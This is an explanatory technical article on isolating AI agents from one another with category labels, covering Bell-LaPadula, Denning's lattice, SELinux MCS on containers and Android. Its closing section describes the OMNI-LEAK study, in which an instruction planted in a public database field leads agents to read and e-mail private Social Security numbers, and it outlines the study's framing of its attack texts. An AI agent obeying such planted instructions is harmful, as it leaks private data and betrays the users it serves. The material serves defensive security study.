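# Category labels for isolating AI agents from one another

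## How category labels work and what changes when agents can communicate

A category is an unranked tag, such as "payroll" or "travel", that a computer system attaches to programs and data. The set of categories on a program or piece of data is its label, and the system compares labels to decide which programs may use which data. The method comes from the handling of classified government documents. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the nonprofit MITRE published a mathematical version of the rules so that a computer could enforce them, according to course notes from Rutgers University. Developers can use the same comparison to separate the data and tools of several AI agents in one system. But agents also send messages to one another, and a message can carry data that the labels are meant to restrict.

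An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions it can call to read a file, query a database, run code or send a message. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives the result as a new observation. The model produces each action from the user's prompt, the trajectory (the list of actions and observations so far in the task) and a memory that persists across tasks. A figure that a tool returns at the second step is therefore an input to every later step.

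For example, a company might run three agents. A payroll agent, labeled {payroll}, reads and updates the salary table. A travel agent, labeled {travel}, books trips and reads e-mails from hotels and airlines. A coordinator, or orchestrator, takes requests from staff, divides them between the other two agents and combines their answers. It handles both kinds of data, so its label is {payroll, travel}. The company wants to keep salary figures from the travel agent, which reads mail from strangers and can send mail to them.

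### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In computer security, a subject is an active party, such as an agent or a process, and an object is anything a subject uses, such as a file, a tool or a database table. Under the principle of least privilege, each subject gets only the access its task needs. The travel agent doesn't need salary data to book a flight, so it gets no access to the salary table, and an attacker who gains control of the agent cannot open the table through it.

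Under discretionary access control, the owner of an object sets its permissions and can change them at will. According to the Rutgers University notes, the U.S. Department of Defense could not accept this in the early 1970s because any user who could read a Top Secret file could then make it readable by everyone. Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets the rules, the system applies them at every access, and neither users nor their programs can override them. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent that can change permissions may follow instructions in its input to do so.

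This kind of attack is called prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Siu and colleagues define this indirect form as one where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. (In the direct form, the text comes from an authorised user and conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the system prompt.) On their account, the words alone are not enough to tell whether an attack has taken place, because the same command to delete a file may be routine cleanup in one setting and sabotage in another. A system can enforce a mandatory access rule without judging the words, so it refuses the travel agent access to the salary table whatever a hotel's e-mail leads the agent to attempt.

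The protection is weaker where one subject holds several categories, as the coordinator does. This problem is older than AI. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it write debugging text over the billing records.

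Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to send output to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies an object and authorises the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler never applies its own licence to the user's request.

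A category label does not record where a request came from. The coordinator holds the category "payroll" whether it is serving a payroll clerk or acting on a sentence, passed along from a hotel's email, that asks for a guest's salary to confirm a booking. The access check passes in both cases.

### The inclusion test and the equality test

Write C(s) for the label of a subject s and C(o) for the label of an object o. The usual access test is inclusion:

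C(o) ⊆ C(s)

The subject must hold every category on the object and may hold others. The coordinator can open the salary table but the travel agent cannot, because {payroll} is a subset of {payroll, travel} but not of {travel}. A trip-cost report that adds an employee's day rate to the price of the flights would have the label {payroll, travel}, so only the coordinator could open it. All three agents can open an office notice with the empty label { }, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Adding a category to an object can only reduce the number of subjects that may use it, while adding one to a subject can only increase the number of objects it may use.

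A stricter test demands the same label on both sides:

C(o) = C(s)

Now the coordinator cannot open the salary table, because it holds a category that the table lacks. It can open only the trip-cost report. Subjects and objects that share a label form a compartment. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the word only for a separation that neither information nor control can cross. A system that applies the equality test to both reading and writing achieves this for everything that passes through labelled objects. Under the inclusion test, the coordinator can read from two compartments at once, so the separation depends on what it does next. SELinux, a security module for Linux, is the best-known software that compares category sets.

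Unlike categories, military secrecy levels are fully ranked, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Any two levels can be compared, and a person with the higher clearance can read everything below it. A company that had only levels would have to rank payroll above travel or travel above payroll, and one of the two agents could then read the other's data. With categories, neither {payroll} nor {travel} contains the other, so neither agent can read the other's files. According to the Rutgers University notes, intelligence agencies have the same need because they hold intercepted signals and reports from human sources at the same level of secrecy, but do not want every analyst who reads the signals to see the reports. Their labels combine a level with a set of categories, and a reader needs both a high enough level and every category on the object. A subject with {Secret,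 {A}} may not read an object with {Confidential, {A, B}} because it lacks B, even though its level is higher.

Each subset of the categories is a possible label, so two categories give four labels, three give eight, and ten give 1,024. Few systems need them all, but every new mixture of data requires another label.

### What an access check leaves open

Both tests control who may open an object. They don't restrict what a subject does with the contents afterwards, unless the system also uses a writing rule designed to do so. Suppose the system applies the inclusion test to both reading and writing. The payroll agent opens the salary table and copies a figure into the office notice, which it may do because the notice has no categories. The travel agent then learns the salary by reading the notice, and all three accesses pass the test.

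*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service. Even when the system blocks all unauthorised access, the service still holds the data that the customer gave it and may pass them to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. The service can keep the data until its owner calls it, write them to a file that its owner can read, or send a message to a process that its owner controls. It can also use covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication, such as the load on the machine. Lampson noted that customers can detect a service that does its job badly from its wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no trace for them to find.

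Lampson's conditions for confinement are hard for AI agents to meet. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps no information from one call to the next, but the agents that Siu and colleagues describe are designed to have persistent memory. A confined program that calls no other program is safe, but Lampson judged this rule of total isolation quite impractical. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine that program too. In the example, if the company confines the payroll agent and lets it write to the coordinator, it must also confine the coordinator, then every agent the coordinator contacts, until the chain reaches a program the company is willing to trust.

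Lampson's service leaks because its owner wrote it to leak, but an agent can leak without anyone designing it to. The salary figure is in the agent's trajectory, so it influences every message the agent composes, and the agent may include the figure because it seems useful for the answer. The access check happened several steps earlier and does not apply to the message.

### The Bell-LaPadula rules

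Bell and LaPadula blocked the path through the office notice with a separate rule for writing. For categories alone, their two rules are as follows.

- Reading: a subject s may read an object o only if C(o) ⊆ C(s).
- Writing: a subject s may write to an object o only if C(s) ⊆ C(o).

The read rule is the inclusion test. The write rule reverses it, so the object must carry every category that the subject holds. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model in modern notation and quotes Bell and LaPadula on the motive. The rules protect containers of information, and a malicious program could defeat the read rule by moving secret contents into a container with a lower label. The write rule, which Bell and LaPadula named the *-property (pronounced "star property"), prevents this. It assumes that anything the subject can read may appear in anything it writes, which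 is a sensible assumption for a language model with the whole trajectory in its input.

"Writing" here means only adding to an object without seeing its contents, which Rushby lists as "append" access. To read an object and also write to it, a subject must satisfy both rules, C(o) ⊆ C(s) and C(s) ⊆ C(o), so C(o) must equal C(s). This is the equality test again, now as a consequence of the two rules.

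The same reasoning applies when a subject s reads one object, o₁, and writes to another, o₂. Then C(o₁) ⊆ C(s) ⊆ C(o₂), so C(o₁) ⊆ C(o₂). Any data that pass through the subject therefore end up in an object with at least the categories of the object they came from. Bell and LaPadula's 1976 report states the *-property as this relation between the two objects, without mentioning the subject's own label, as lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) show.

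The table applies each rule to the three agents and to four objects: the salary table {payroll}, the bookings {travel}, the trip-cost report {payroll, travel} and the office notice { }.

| Agent | Inclusion test for both reading and writing | Equality test for both reading and writing | Bell-LaPadula: may read | Bell-LaPadula: may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent {payroll} | salary table, notice | salary table | salary table, notice | salary table, report |
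| Travel agent {travel} | bookings, notice | bookings | bookings, notice | bookings, report |
| Coordinator {payroll, travel} | all four | report | all four | report |

Bell-LaPadula stops the payroll agent from writing to the notice, which removes that leak. The coordinator can read everything but can write only to the trip-cost report, which neither of the other agents can read. The same thing happens in human organisations. According to the Rutgers University notes, when an analyst with access to projects A and B writes a report that draws on both, analysts with access to only one of the projects may not read it.

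### Messages and Denning's lattice

A message is an object that one agent writes and another reads. Let agent a send a message m to agent b. The write rule requires C(a) ⊆ C(m), and the read rule requires C(m) ⊆ C(b). Together they give

C(a) ⊆ C(b)

Agent a may send messages to agent b only if b holds all of a's categories, that is, if C(a) ⊆ C(b). By the same argument, b may reply only if C(b) ⊆ C(a). Both conditions hold only if C(a) = C(b), so two agents with different labels cannot hold a two-way conversation under these rules. Changing the labels on the messages does not help, because neither condition depends on them.

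In the example, the payroll agent and the travel agent may each write to the coordinator, since {payroll} and {travel} are both subsets of {payroll, travel}. The coordinator may not write to either of them, and they may not write to each other. This is almost the reverse of what an orchestrator needs, because its work begins with sending instructions to the other agents, and under these rules it can only receive. The restriction exists because a request from the coordinator to the travel agent may contain something the coordinator has read in the salary table.

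*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general theory behind this result. Denning observed that most systems of her time checked each immediate access but ignored the paths that permissions open up in combination. She cited a proof that in systems with an access matrix (a table of which subject may do what to which object), it can be undecidable whether a right will leak to a given process. She wanted to find restrictions that would make this question decidable and easy to answer.

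The model has five components: objects, processes, security classes, a flow relation and a combining operator. The relation A → B holds when information in class A may flow into class B. The join operator ⊕ gives the class of any result computed from A and B. When classes are built from categories, each class is a subset of a fixed set of categories, A → B holds when B includes every category in A, and the join is the union. In Denning's example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a mixture of medical and financial information may flow only into objects that carry both categories. Denning calls a system secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that violates the relation.

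She then shows that under modest assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For {payroll} and {travel}, the least upper bound is {payroll, travel}, the lowest label that a mixture of the two can have. The greatest lower bound is { }, and only data with that label may flow to both.

The flow rule is transitive: if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A system can therefore check any chain of steps by checking each step, however many agents relay the data, without a view of the whole network. With category labels, each check compares two sets of categories.

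The other is antisymmetry: if A → B and B → A, then A = B. Denning justifies it on the practical grounds that if anything in either class can move to the other, one of the two classes is unnecessary. The principle applies to two-way conversation between agents and to any closed loop of messages. If the coordinator writes to the payroll agent, the payroll agent to the travel agent, and the travel agent back to the coordinator, then each label must be a subset of the next, so all three must be equal. If a company lets its coordinator converse freely with both of the other agents, all three share a single compartment for purposes of information flow, even if the configuration files give them different labels.

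Passing only messages that contain no salary figures is not a safe way to avoid this, because a message can reveal pay without stating it. Denning describes such leaks in programs as implicit flows. After the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts with some other value, b reveals whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Similarly, if the coordinator orders business-class seats only for staff who earn above a certain salary, the travel agent can infer something about pay from each order, and also from the absence of an upgrade, though no message contains a figure. The flow rule handles this case without inspecting the messages, because the label of the order follows from what the coordinator has read.

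The rule has limits. Denning restricted the model to operations that transfer information, including sending messages, and left out covert channels. She also pointed out that a program can leak information through the enforcement mechanism by causing a pattern of violations that an outsider later reads in the record of aborted operations. The model does not replace access control, because it separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and Denning thought a practical system needs controls on both.

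### Ways to let the conversation happen

Without changing the rules, the company in the example can give all three agents the label {payroll, travel}, which lets them all communicate with one another but gives up the separation. It can also keep the labels and accept one-way communication. The payroll and travel agents then get their instructions another way, perhaps directly from staff, and send their results up to a coordinator that only compiles reports.

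The Bell-LaPadula model allows more flexibility because it distinguishes a subject's clearance from its current level. Rushby explains that the clearance is fixed and sets the most a user may ever see, while the user chooses the current level, which may be lower. A coordinator cleared for {payroll, travel} could run one session with the label {travel}, in which it converses freely with the travel agent and cannot open the salary table, and another with the label {payroll}. In each session the coordinator's label equals that of the agent it talks to, so the model permits the conversation. But the coordinator must not carry anything from the payroll session into the travel session, and it would if it had a persistent memory. The company would therefore have to start every session with an empty trajectory and keep a separate memory for each label. Even then, no session could handle a request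 that needs both kinds of data and a reply to one of the single-category agents.

Some designs start a subject's label low and raise it as the subject reads data, which Denning calls dynamic binding. The coordinator could exchange messages with the travel agent until the coordinator opened the salary table, after which it could only receive them. Denning warns against binding everything this way, because a user without clearance could then gain it by reading secret data.

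The remaining option is an exception to the write rule. According to Rushby, the Bell and LaPadula model included one from the start, dividing subjects into trusted and untrusted and applying the *-property only to the untrusted. A trusted subject may therefore read under {payroll, travel} and write under {travel}. Organisations use trusted subjects to produce sanitised copies, such as a report on A and B with the B material removed so that the A analysts can read it. Deliberately removing a category from data is called declassification. According to the Rutgers University notes, the security of the system then depends on the trusted programs.

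In a system of AI agents, the coordinator is the natural candidate for a trusted subject, but it is poorly suited to the role. The two rules allow instructions to travel upward. A travel agent that has read a hostile e-mail may pass its text to the coordinator, because {travel} ⊆ {payroll, travel} and the confidentiality rules take no account of whether the text is honest. Under the strict write rule the damage stays small, because the coordinator can write only where the travel agent cannot read. If the coordinator is a trusted subject, however, it can write back to the travel agent. It is then in the same position as Hardy's compiler, with authority over both kinds of data and a request from a party entitled to only one of them.

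## SELinux: category labels on containers and phone apps

SELinux runs inside the Linux kernel, where it labels every process, file and socket and checks the labels when a process tries to use an object. Multi-Category Security (MCS) is the part of SELinux that compares categories, and container software uses it to isolate containers from one another. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the file system and the network but shares the host's kernel with other containers. Companies often run agents in containers, so an agent may have a category label that nobody on the team chose. By default, these labels prevent one container from accessing another's files, but they have little effect on messages between containers.

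### Three checks on one file

Suppose the payroll agent runs in a container and tries to open the salary table, a file on the same machine. The kernel first checks the ordinary discretionary Linux permissions, which the file's owner can change. If they allow the access, SELinux applies type enforcement. Every process and file has a type, and the policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. In an introduction to container separation, Red Hat engineers give the example of a rule that lets any process of type `container_t` open and read any file of type `container_file_t`. The rule contains no file names, paths or Linux users. It gives containers no access to the host's own files, which have other types, but it does not distinguish between two containers, because both have the type `container_t`.

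The third check makes that distinction. It requires the process to hold every category on the file (C(o) ⊆ C(s)). According to Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality*, the kernel compares categories after the other two checks, so this comparison can only restrict access further. Oracle's *Extending SELinux Policies with Multi-Category Security* gives the same order. An agent that holds every category on a machine still cannot open files that the other checks refuse.

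A process in a container might have the label `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c12,c300`. The first three fields are an SELinux user, a role and the type. The `s0` is a secrecy level, but it ranks nothing because MCS on its own has only one level. The last part lists the process's categories, c12 and c300, from the 1,024 available (c0 to c1023). Administrators can give the numbers names such as "Payroll" or "Marketing" for users' convenience, but according to Red Hat's manual, MCS works the same without them.

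The comparison applies only to processes whose type the policy marks as constrained by MCS. In *mcs, various*, a set of proposed changes to the reference policy from which Linux distributions derive their own, Groombridge (2021) explains that a process of any other type has unchecked access to objects with categories. Red Hat's default policy applies MCS to containers and virtual machines, among others, but not to logged-in users. An agent that a developer starts from the command line can therefore open a file in the "payroll" category without holding that category, if the first two checks pass. To change this, an administrator must add a rule that marks the user type as constrained.

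MCS is only partly mandatory. Users can add categories they hold to their own files and remove them again. Debian's manual page *mcs* calls MCS a discretionary model in which the only mandatory part is the set of categories the administrator authorises for each user. An agent that runs with a user's authority can therefore remove the "payroll" category from that user's files, and a prompt injection could lead it to do so.

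### Random pairs of categories

Container software assigns categories regardless of what the data are. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, groups containers into pods and uses a program called a container runtime to start them. According to Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* (2026), if a pod has no SELinux label of its own, the runtime gives it a unique random one. A process that escapes from its container then still cannot read the data of any other container on the host.

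Debian's *selinux_linux.go*, a source file from a library for container tools, shows how the draw works. The code picks two random numbers from 0 to 1023 and starts again if they are equal. It puts the smaller number first, so that c12,c300 and c300,c12 count as the same label, and then applies the pair to both the container's processes and its files. The number of possible pairs is

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

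A set cannot contain a different set of the same size, so under the inclusion test a container with {c12, c300} cannot open a file with {c12, c45}, although they share a category. Between containers with random pairs, the inclusion test gives the same result as the equality test. Single categories would work the same way, but they would allow only 1,024 distinct labels.

If the software drew pairs without checking for duplicates, two containers could end up in the same compartment by accident. For n containers, the chance of at least one clash is approximately

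P ≈ 1 − e^(−n(n−1) / (2 × 523,776))

The chance of a clash is about 0.9% with 100 containers, which form 4,950 pairs, and about 61% with 1,000 containers, which form 499,500 pairs.

Current runtimes check for duplicate category pairs. The library that Debian distributes keeps a list of the labels in use and draws again if a new pair is already on it. It also reserves one pair, c1022,c1023, for a special purpose, which leaves 523,775 for ordinary containers. pkg.go.dev's *label* (2026) documents a similar list in version 1.7.31 of containerd, a widely used runtime. containerd does not reserve the same categories twice, and it frees them only when no label uses them any longer.

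A tool that starts afresh with each command can't rely on a list in memory, because the list would be empty every time. Debian's *layers.go*, from a library that manages container storage, rebuilds the list from the labels of all stored layers whenever it loads them. When Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, added SELinux support, it had Docker save each container's label in a file and reserve the labels again after a restart. According to the commit message, the scheme could handle about 500,000 containers.

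The check covers only the labels in one list, so two container tools that keep separate lists on the same machine can still draw the same pair. With 100 containers under each tool, the chance that the tools share at least one pair is 100 × 100 / 523,776, or about 1.9%.

Random pairs can also give a coordinator access to unrelated containers. Suppose the payroll agent has {c12, c300} and the travel agent has {c45, c871}. A coordinator that must open the files of both needs all four categories, and an administrator has to set that label by hand. Those four categories form six pairs. Two belong to the payroll and travel agents, but the runtime may give any of the other four, such as {c12, c45}, to an unrelated container, whose files the coordinator could then open. The list of labels in use would not prevent this, because the runtime checks it only for exact matches.

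The risk is tiny with two agents, but a coordinator for ten agents would hold twenty categories. These form 190 pairs, 180 of which belong to none of its agents. If 1,000 other containers ran on the same host, the chance that at least one had one of those 180 pairs would be about 29%. An administrator could avoid the overlap by reserving the higher numbers for labels set by hand, since the calling program can reduce the range from which the library draws.

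### Shared volumes, pods and namespaces

Agents that work together often need to share files. Kubernetes gives pods storage as volumes, and by default the runtime relabels every file in a volume to match the pod that uses it. If a payroll pod and then a travel pod with a different random label mounted the same folder, the runtime would relabel the files for the travel pod, and the payroll pod would lose access.

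One way around this is to remove the categories from the shared files, so that any container passes the comparison. According to *package label*, the documentation of another part of the SELinux library, marking a volume as shared changes its label to plain `s0`, which lets all containers share the content. A Kubernetes design document, in a copy hosted by CNCFStack, calls the removal of categories "a big security risk" because it opens the resource to any container on the system with the same SELinux type. Normally a container can access only the volumes attached to it, so the exposure matters most if a process escapes or an administrator attaches the wrong folder, both of which category labels are meant to protect against.

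The other way is to give both pods the same label. They can then share the volume, but the category check no longer separates any of their other files.

Kubernetes has a newer method that mounts a whole volume under a single label instead of relabelling files one at a time, so it takes the same time however many files the volume holds. Two pods with different labels then cannot both mount the volume on one machine. The second waits until the first has ended, which makes the conflict easier to see. The Kubernetes project left this behaviour off by default for most volumes in version 1.36 and expected to turn it on in version 1.37. Meanwhile, it offered an optional monitor that warns administrators about conflicts. Because the warnings could reveal information, Kubernetes may hide the other pod's name when the two pods belong to different namespaces.

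Categories do not separate containers in the same Kubernetes pod. These containers share one SELinux label because, according to the Kubernetes design document, isolating them from each other was not a goal. If a company runs an agent and its database tool in separate containers of the same pod, both are in the same compartment.

A namespace is a named group of pods, often one per project or team. In plain Kubernetes, pods in the same namespace receive different random labels unless someone sets them. In OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, they have the same categories by default. OKD's *Managing security context constraints*, the manual for the community edition of OpenShift, describes a default profile called "restricted", which requires each pod to run with the MCS label allocated to its namespace. According to Red Hat's *About pre-allocated security context constraints values*,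 if nobody has set a level, OpenShift reads one from an annotation on the namespace and fills it in before the pod starts. Pods under the "privileged" profile may run with any MCS label, according to OKD.

| Where the payroll and travel agents run | Their categories by default | Does MCS separate their files? |
|---|---|---|
| Two containers in one pod | Same | No |
| Two pods in one OpenShift namespace, "restricted" profile | Same | No |
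| Two pods in one plain Kubernetes namespace | Different random pairs | Yes, except for files without categories |
| Two pods in different OpenShift namespaces, "restricted" profile | Allocated to each namespace | Yes, except for files without categories |

A team that builds a payroll agent, a travel agent and a coordinator as one project would probably put them in one namespace. OpenShift would then give all three agents the same label. To separate them by category, the team would have to create a namespace for each agent or set the labels itself.

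### Reading, writing and relabelling

MCS doesn't stop a process with access to two compartments from moving data between them. In Gentoo Linux's copy of the reference policy, a single rule covers opening, reading, writing, appending to, creating, renaming and deleting files. It requires the categories of the process to include those of the file. An earlier version had several rules for these operations, and a commit in Gentoo's archive merged them because they all contained the same expression. MCS therefore applies the same test to reading and writing, and has no equivalent of the *-property, the Bell-LaPadula write rule.

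To see the effect, let c0 stand for payroll and c1 for travel. The coordinator holds {c0, c1}.

1. It opens the salary table, which has {c0}. The test passes because {c0} ⊆ {c0, c1}.
2. It writes a salary figure into the bookings file, which has {c1}. The test passes because {c1} ⊆ {c0, c1}.
3. The travel agent, which holds {c1}, opens the bookings file. The test passes because {c1} ⊆ {c1}.

The travel agent now has the salary figure, although it never had access to the salary table. A company might accept this arrangement for a human employee with access to both departments, and trust the employee to put the data in the right place. It has much less reason to trust a language model that has just read a stranger's e-mail.

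The coordinator may be able to relabel a file instead of copying its contents. The same category rule governs label changes, and a process may give a file any set of categories that it holds itself. MCS would allow the coordinator to remove c0 from the salary table and add c1. Only ordinary permissions and type enforcement could prevent this.

The policy also leaves open a small covert channel in the other direction, of the kind Lampson described. It does not stop a process from looking up a file's attributes, such as its size or the time of its last change. If the payroll agent's file sits in a folder that the travel agent may search, the payroll agent could signal by changing the file's length, and the travel agent could read the signal without opening the file.

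### Sockets and network messages

Agents exchange messages through sockets, the endpoints of a connection between two processes. The reference policy applies categories to sockets, but the results depend on the kind of socket.

Unix sockets connect processes on the same machine. To send a single message to another process's socket, the sender must hold all of the receiver's categories. The coordinator can therefore send messages to the travel agent but not receive them from it, whereas Bell-LaPadula permits only messages from the travel agent to the coordinator.

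For a continuous connection over a Unix socket, the policy requires the connecting process to hold all the categories of the listening process. The coordinator can connect to the payroll agent and the travel agent, but neither agent can connect to the coordinator or to the other agent. The kernel compares the categories when the connection opens. After that, data can pass in both directions, and the category rule does not stop the coordinator from forwarding to one agent what it received from the other.

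The rule reverses again for network traffic. The receiver must hold the categories of the sender or the packet, which matches the direction in Bell-LaPadula. The travel agent may send to the coordinator, but the coordinator may not reply. An ordinary TCP connection needs packets in both directions, so it would work only between agents with equal labels.

This rule often has no effect, because it relies on the kernel comparing labels on network traffic, and most systems have not set those labels up. A commit in Gentoo's archive added a setting that enforces these checks even when network labels are not configured, but left it off by default, with the explanation that "most systems don't want/need this".

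| Channel | Category rule | Coordinator to travel agent | Travel agent to coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix socket, single message | Sender holds all of receiver's categories | Allowed | Refused |
| Unix socket, connection | Connecting process holds all of listener's categories | Allowed | Only over a connection that the coordinator opened |
| Network with labels | Receiver holds all of sender's categories | Refused | Allowed |
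| Network without labels | None | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row usually applies to agents in separate containers, which generally communicate over the network. On such a system, the payroll agent can send a salary figure straight to the travel agent without a category check. Type enforcement or a firewall may still block the connection, but neither compares categories. Even when the agents cannot reach each other, they can pass data without a category check through a service that both can reach over the network, such as a package repository.

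### What SELinux contributes to agent security

*Every layer counts*, Red Hat's May 2026 guidance for running AI agents, proposes six layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the layer above has failed. It advises readers to assume that the agent will be compromised. SELinux belongs to the lowest layer, the hardened platform. According to the guidance, a compromised agent on a system without SELinux could read users' encrypted passwords in `/etc/shadow`, open a raw network socket and contact an outside server. With SELinux in enforcing mode, the kernel blocks all three.

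These measures protect the host from an agent rather than separating agents from one another, and categories contribute little to them. A system file such as `/etc/passwd` has no categories in its label, as the example from Red Hat's engineers shows, so every container would pass the MCS comparison. Type enforcement keeps containers away from such files instead. The agent guidance doesn't mention categories, and it assigns control over outside connections to a separate firewall that filters traffic by domain name.

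The guidance also describes a gap inside the pod, where an agent's own program has the same permissions as a tool such as `curl`, which sends web requests from the command line. If a prompt injection makes the agent run `curl`, the platform cannot tell the resulting request from a legitimate one. Red Hat plans to close the gap with OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that identifies the program behind each request by a cryptographic hash of the program's file. An administrator can then let the agent's program reach a code-hosting site but block `curl` from reaching it.

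But neither SELinux nor OpenShell can separate two roles that a single program performs. When the coordinator answers a payroll clerk and then books a flight, both tasks run in one process with one label. The salary figures and the hotel's e-mail are both ordinary text in the same trajectory in that process's memory, and the kernel does not record which sentence came from which file.

Under the reference policy, a process may drop categories from its own label if type enforcement permits it. The coordinator could start with {payroll, travel}, finish the payroll task and drop to {travel} before it contacts the travel agent. The kernel would then deny it access to the salary table, and it could not take the payroll category back. However, any salary data it had already read would remain in its trajectory.

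The company would therefore still need a fresh session for each role. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends something similar for agents that write and run code on Kubernetes. Each session gets its own temporary sandbox, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry material from one session to the next. The framework assumes that an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection controls all of the agent's later tool calls. The paper presents it as a design and reports no measured attack rates.

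Podala Narasimha also points out that ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel vulnerability can be enough to let a process escape its container. SELinux runs inside that kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore SELinux's labels. For code that an agent generates, he recommends a small virtual machine with its own kernel or gVisor, a program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. Both add a second barrier behind the category check, but neither restricts the messages that agents may legitimately send.

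### Android apps: separate files, shared messages

Android uses SELinux categories on a very large scale, for apps that constantly exchange messages. Each app gets its own Linux user ID. Since Android 9, apps built for that version or later also get their own categories, which the system computes from that user ID rather than choosing at random.

Under the policy of Unplugged, a phone operating system derived from Android, an app can open another app's private file only if it holds all the categories on the file or the policy lists its type as trusted. Since ordinary apps have different categories, a travel app cannot open a banking app's files.

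The rule covers opening a file but not reading or writing it, so that apps can use files that are already open. Suppose a user wants to send a picture from a photo app in a chat. The photo app opens the picture and passes the open file to the chat app, which can read that picture but not the rest of the photo app's folder. The open file acts like one of Hardy's capabilities. Agents could share data in the same way, one file at a time, without any agent being given an extra category.

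Older versions of the Android policy took more from Bell-LaPadula than the reference policy's MCS rules do. The rules Smalley (2012) wrote for operations between processes forbid a process to read from another that has categories it lacks. They also forbid it to write to another that lacks categories it has. Processes that the policy trusts are exempt. In a copy of the policy from AICP, another Android derivative, writing to a file requires equal labels, except for apps' data files and pipes, which carry a stream of data between two processes. According to a comment in that copy, pipes are exempt so that processes can communicate through pipes they receive over a local socket or over Binder, Android's system for calls between apps.

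Android does not apply the category comparison to Binder calls, because it expects apps to call one another. An app that accepts calls must rely on Android's permission system and its own code to decide what each caller may ask for. Its categories protect its stored files against direct access, but they do not stop the app from returning the contents to a caller that asks for them.

The result is the confused deputy problem again, now among apps written by strangers. Felt and colleagues named it permission re-delegation in a 2011 paper of the same title. It occurs when an app with a permission carries out a privileged action for an app without it. For example, a game that the user has denied location access can still learn the phone's location from a map app that answers requests from any caller. They demonstrated such attacks on apps that came with Android, and developers confirmed several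 of the weaknesses as bugs. Per-app categories would not have stopped these attacks, because the attacking app sends a message instead of opening a protected file.

Their proposed defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after it receives a message from an app with fewer. They built versions for Android and for a web browser, and the Android version prevented the attacks they had found. Applied to categories, the rule would give the receiver only those that both sides hold. If the travel agent sent a request to the coordinator, the coordinator would continue with

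{payroll, travel} ∩ {travel} = {travel}

The kernel would then stop it from opening the salary table, even if the request included a sentence from a hotel's e-mail asking for a guest's pay. MCS alone would let the coordinator open the table, because the label stays the same no matter who made the request.

The defence works best for a program that fetches data only when a request arrives, because the reduction does not remove data the coordinator has already read. It would also block some legitimate work. If the travel agent asked for a trip-cost report that includes an employee's day rate, the coordinator could not look up the rate, even if the finished report would go only to the payroll department.

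## OMNI-LEAK: a planted instruction that moves data past access controls

Limiting an agent to the requesting user's access gives no protection when that user has full access. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. An attacker who cannot open a private table plants an instruction in a public one and waits for a user with access to both to ask an ordinary question. The agents then use that user's valid access to read the private table and e-mail its contents to the attacker.

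### The system and the route of the leak

The system has an orchestrator agent and two agents under it. The database agent turns plain-language questions into database queries, and the email agent writes a message and sends it to whatever address it receives. Only the orchestrator has a view of the whole system, and the other two agents have no information about each other.

The database holds employee records in a public table and a private one, which includes Social Security numbers. The database agent's access to the private table depends on who is using the system. When an unprivileged user asks a question, the agent can neither query that table nor find out that it exists. An attacker with an ordinary account therefore cannot get the private data by typing malicious requests, however persuasive, and the attack instead works indirectly.

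1. The attacker puts an instruction into the public table, in the field for the name of a department.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the public table to answer it, and the instruction enters the agent's trajectory.
3. The database agent follows the instruction and reads the Social Security numbers from the private table.
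4. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator, together with a request to send them to a particular address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the message.

Naik and colleagues don't specify how the attacker gets the text into the table, since that depends on the company. An entry-level employee might have permission to add records, or a customer might submit a complaint that the company's software files automatically.

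The paper calls the system representative of industry use and lists companies that sell or explore orchestrators, but the abstract Naik and colleagues posted online describes it as "a likely future use case".

### Design of the experiment

The team wrote ten attack texts. Three present the leak as a step the agent must complete before it can continue, three present it as an audit or policy requirement, and three demand an answer in a fixed layout with a place for the numbers. The tenth combines all three approaches.

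Each text has two versions. The explicit version names the private table and gives the exact query that reads it. The implicit version is for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is organised. In a privileged session, the database agent can still find the private table on its own, because its standing instructions are to begin every task by listing the tables.

The three databases differ in size. In the small one, each table has two columns and five rows. The medium one has five columns and 20 rows per table, and the large one has ten columns and 100 rows. The team tested five models from 2025 with five harmless user questions and repeated each combination ten times. For each model, that makes

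10 attacks × 2 versions × 3 databases × 5 questions × 10 repeats = 3,000 runs

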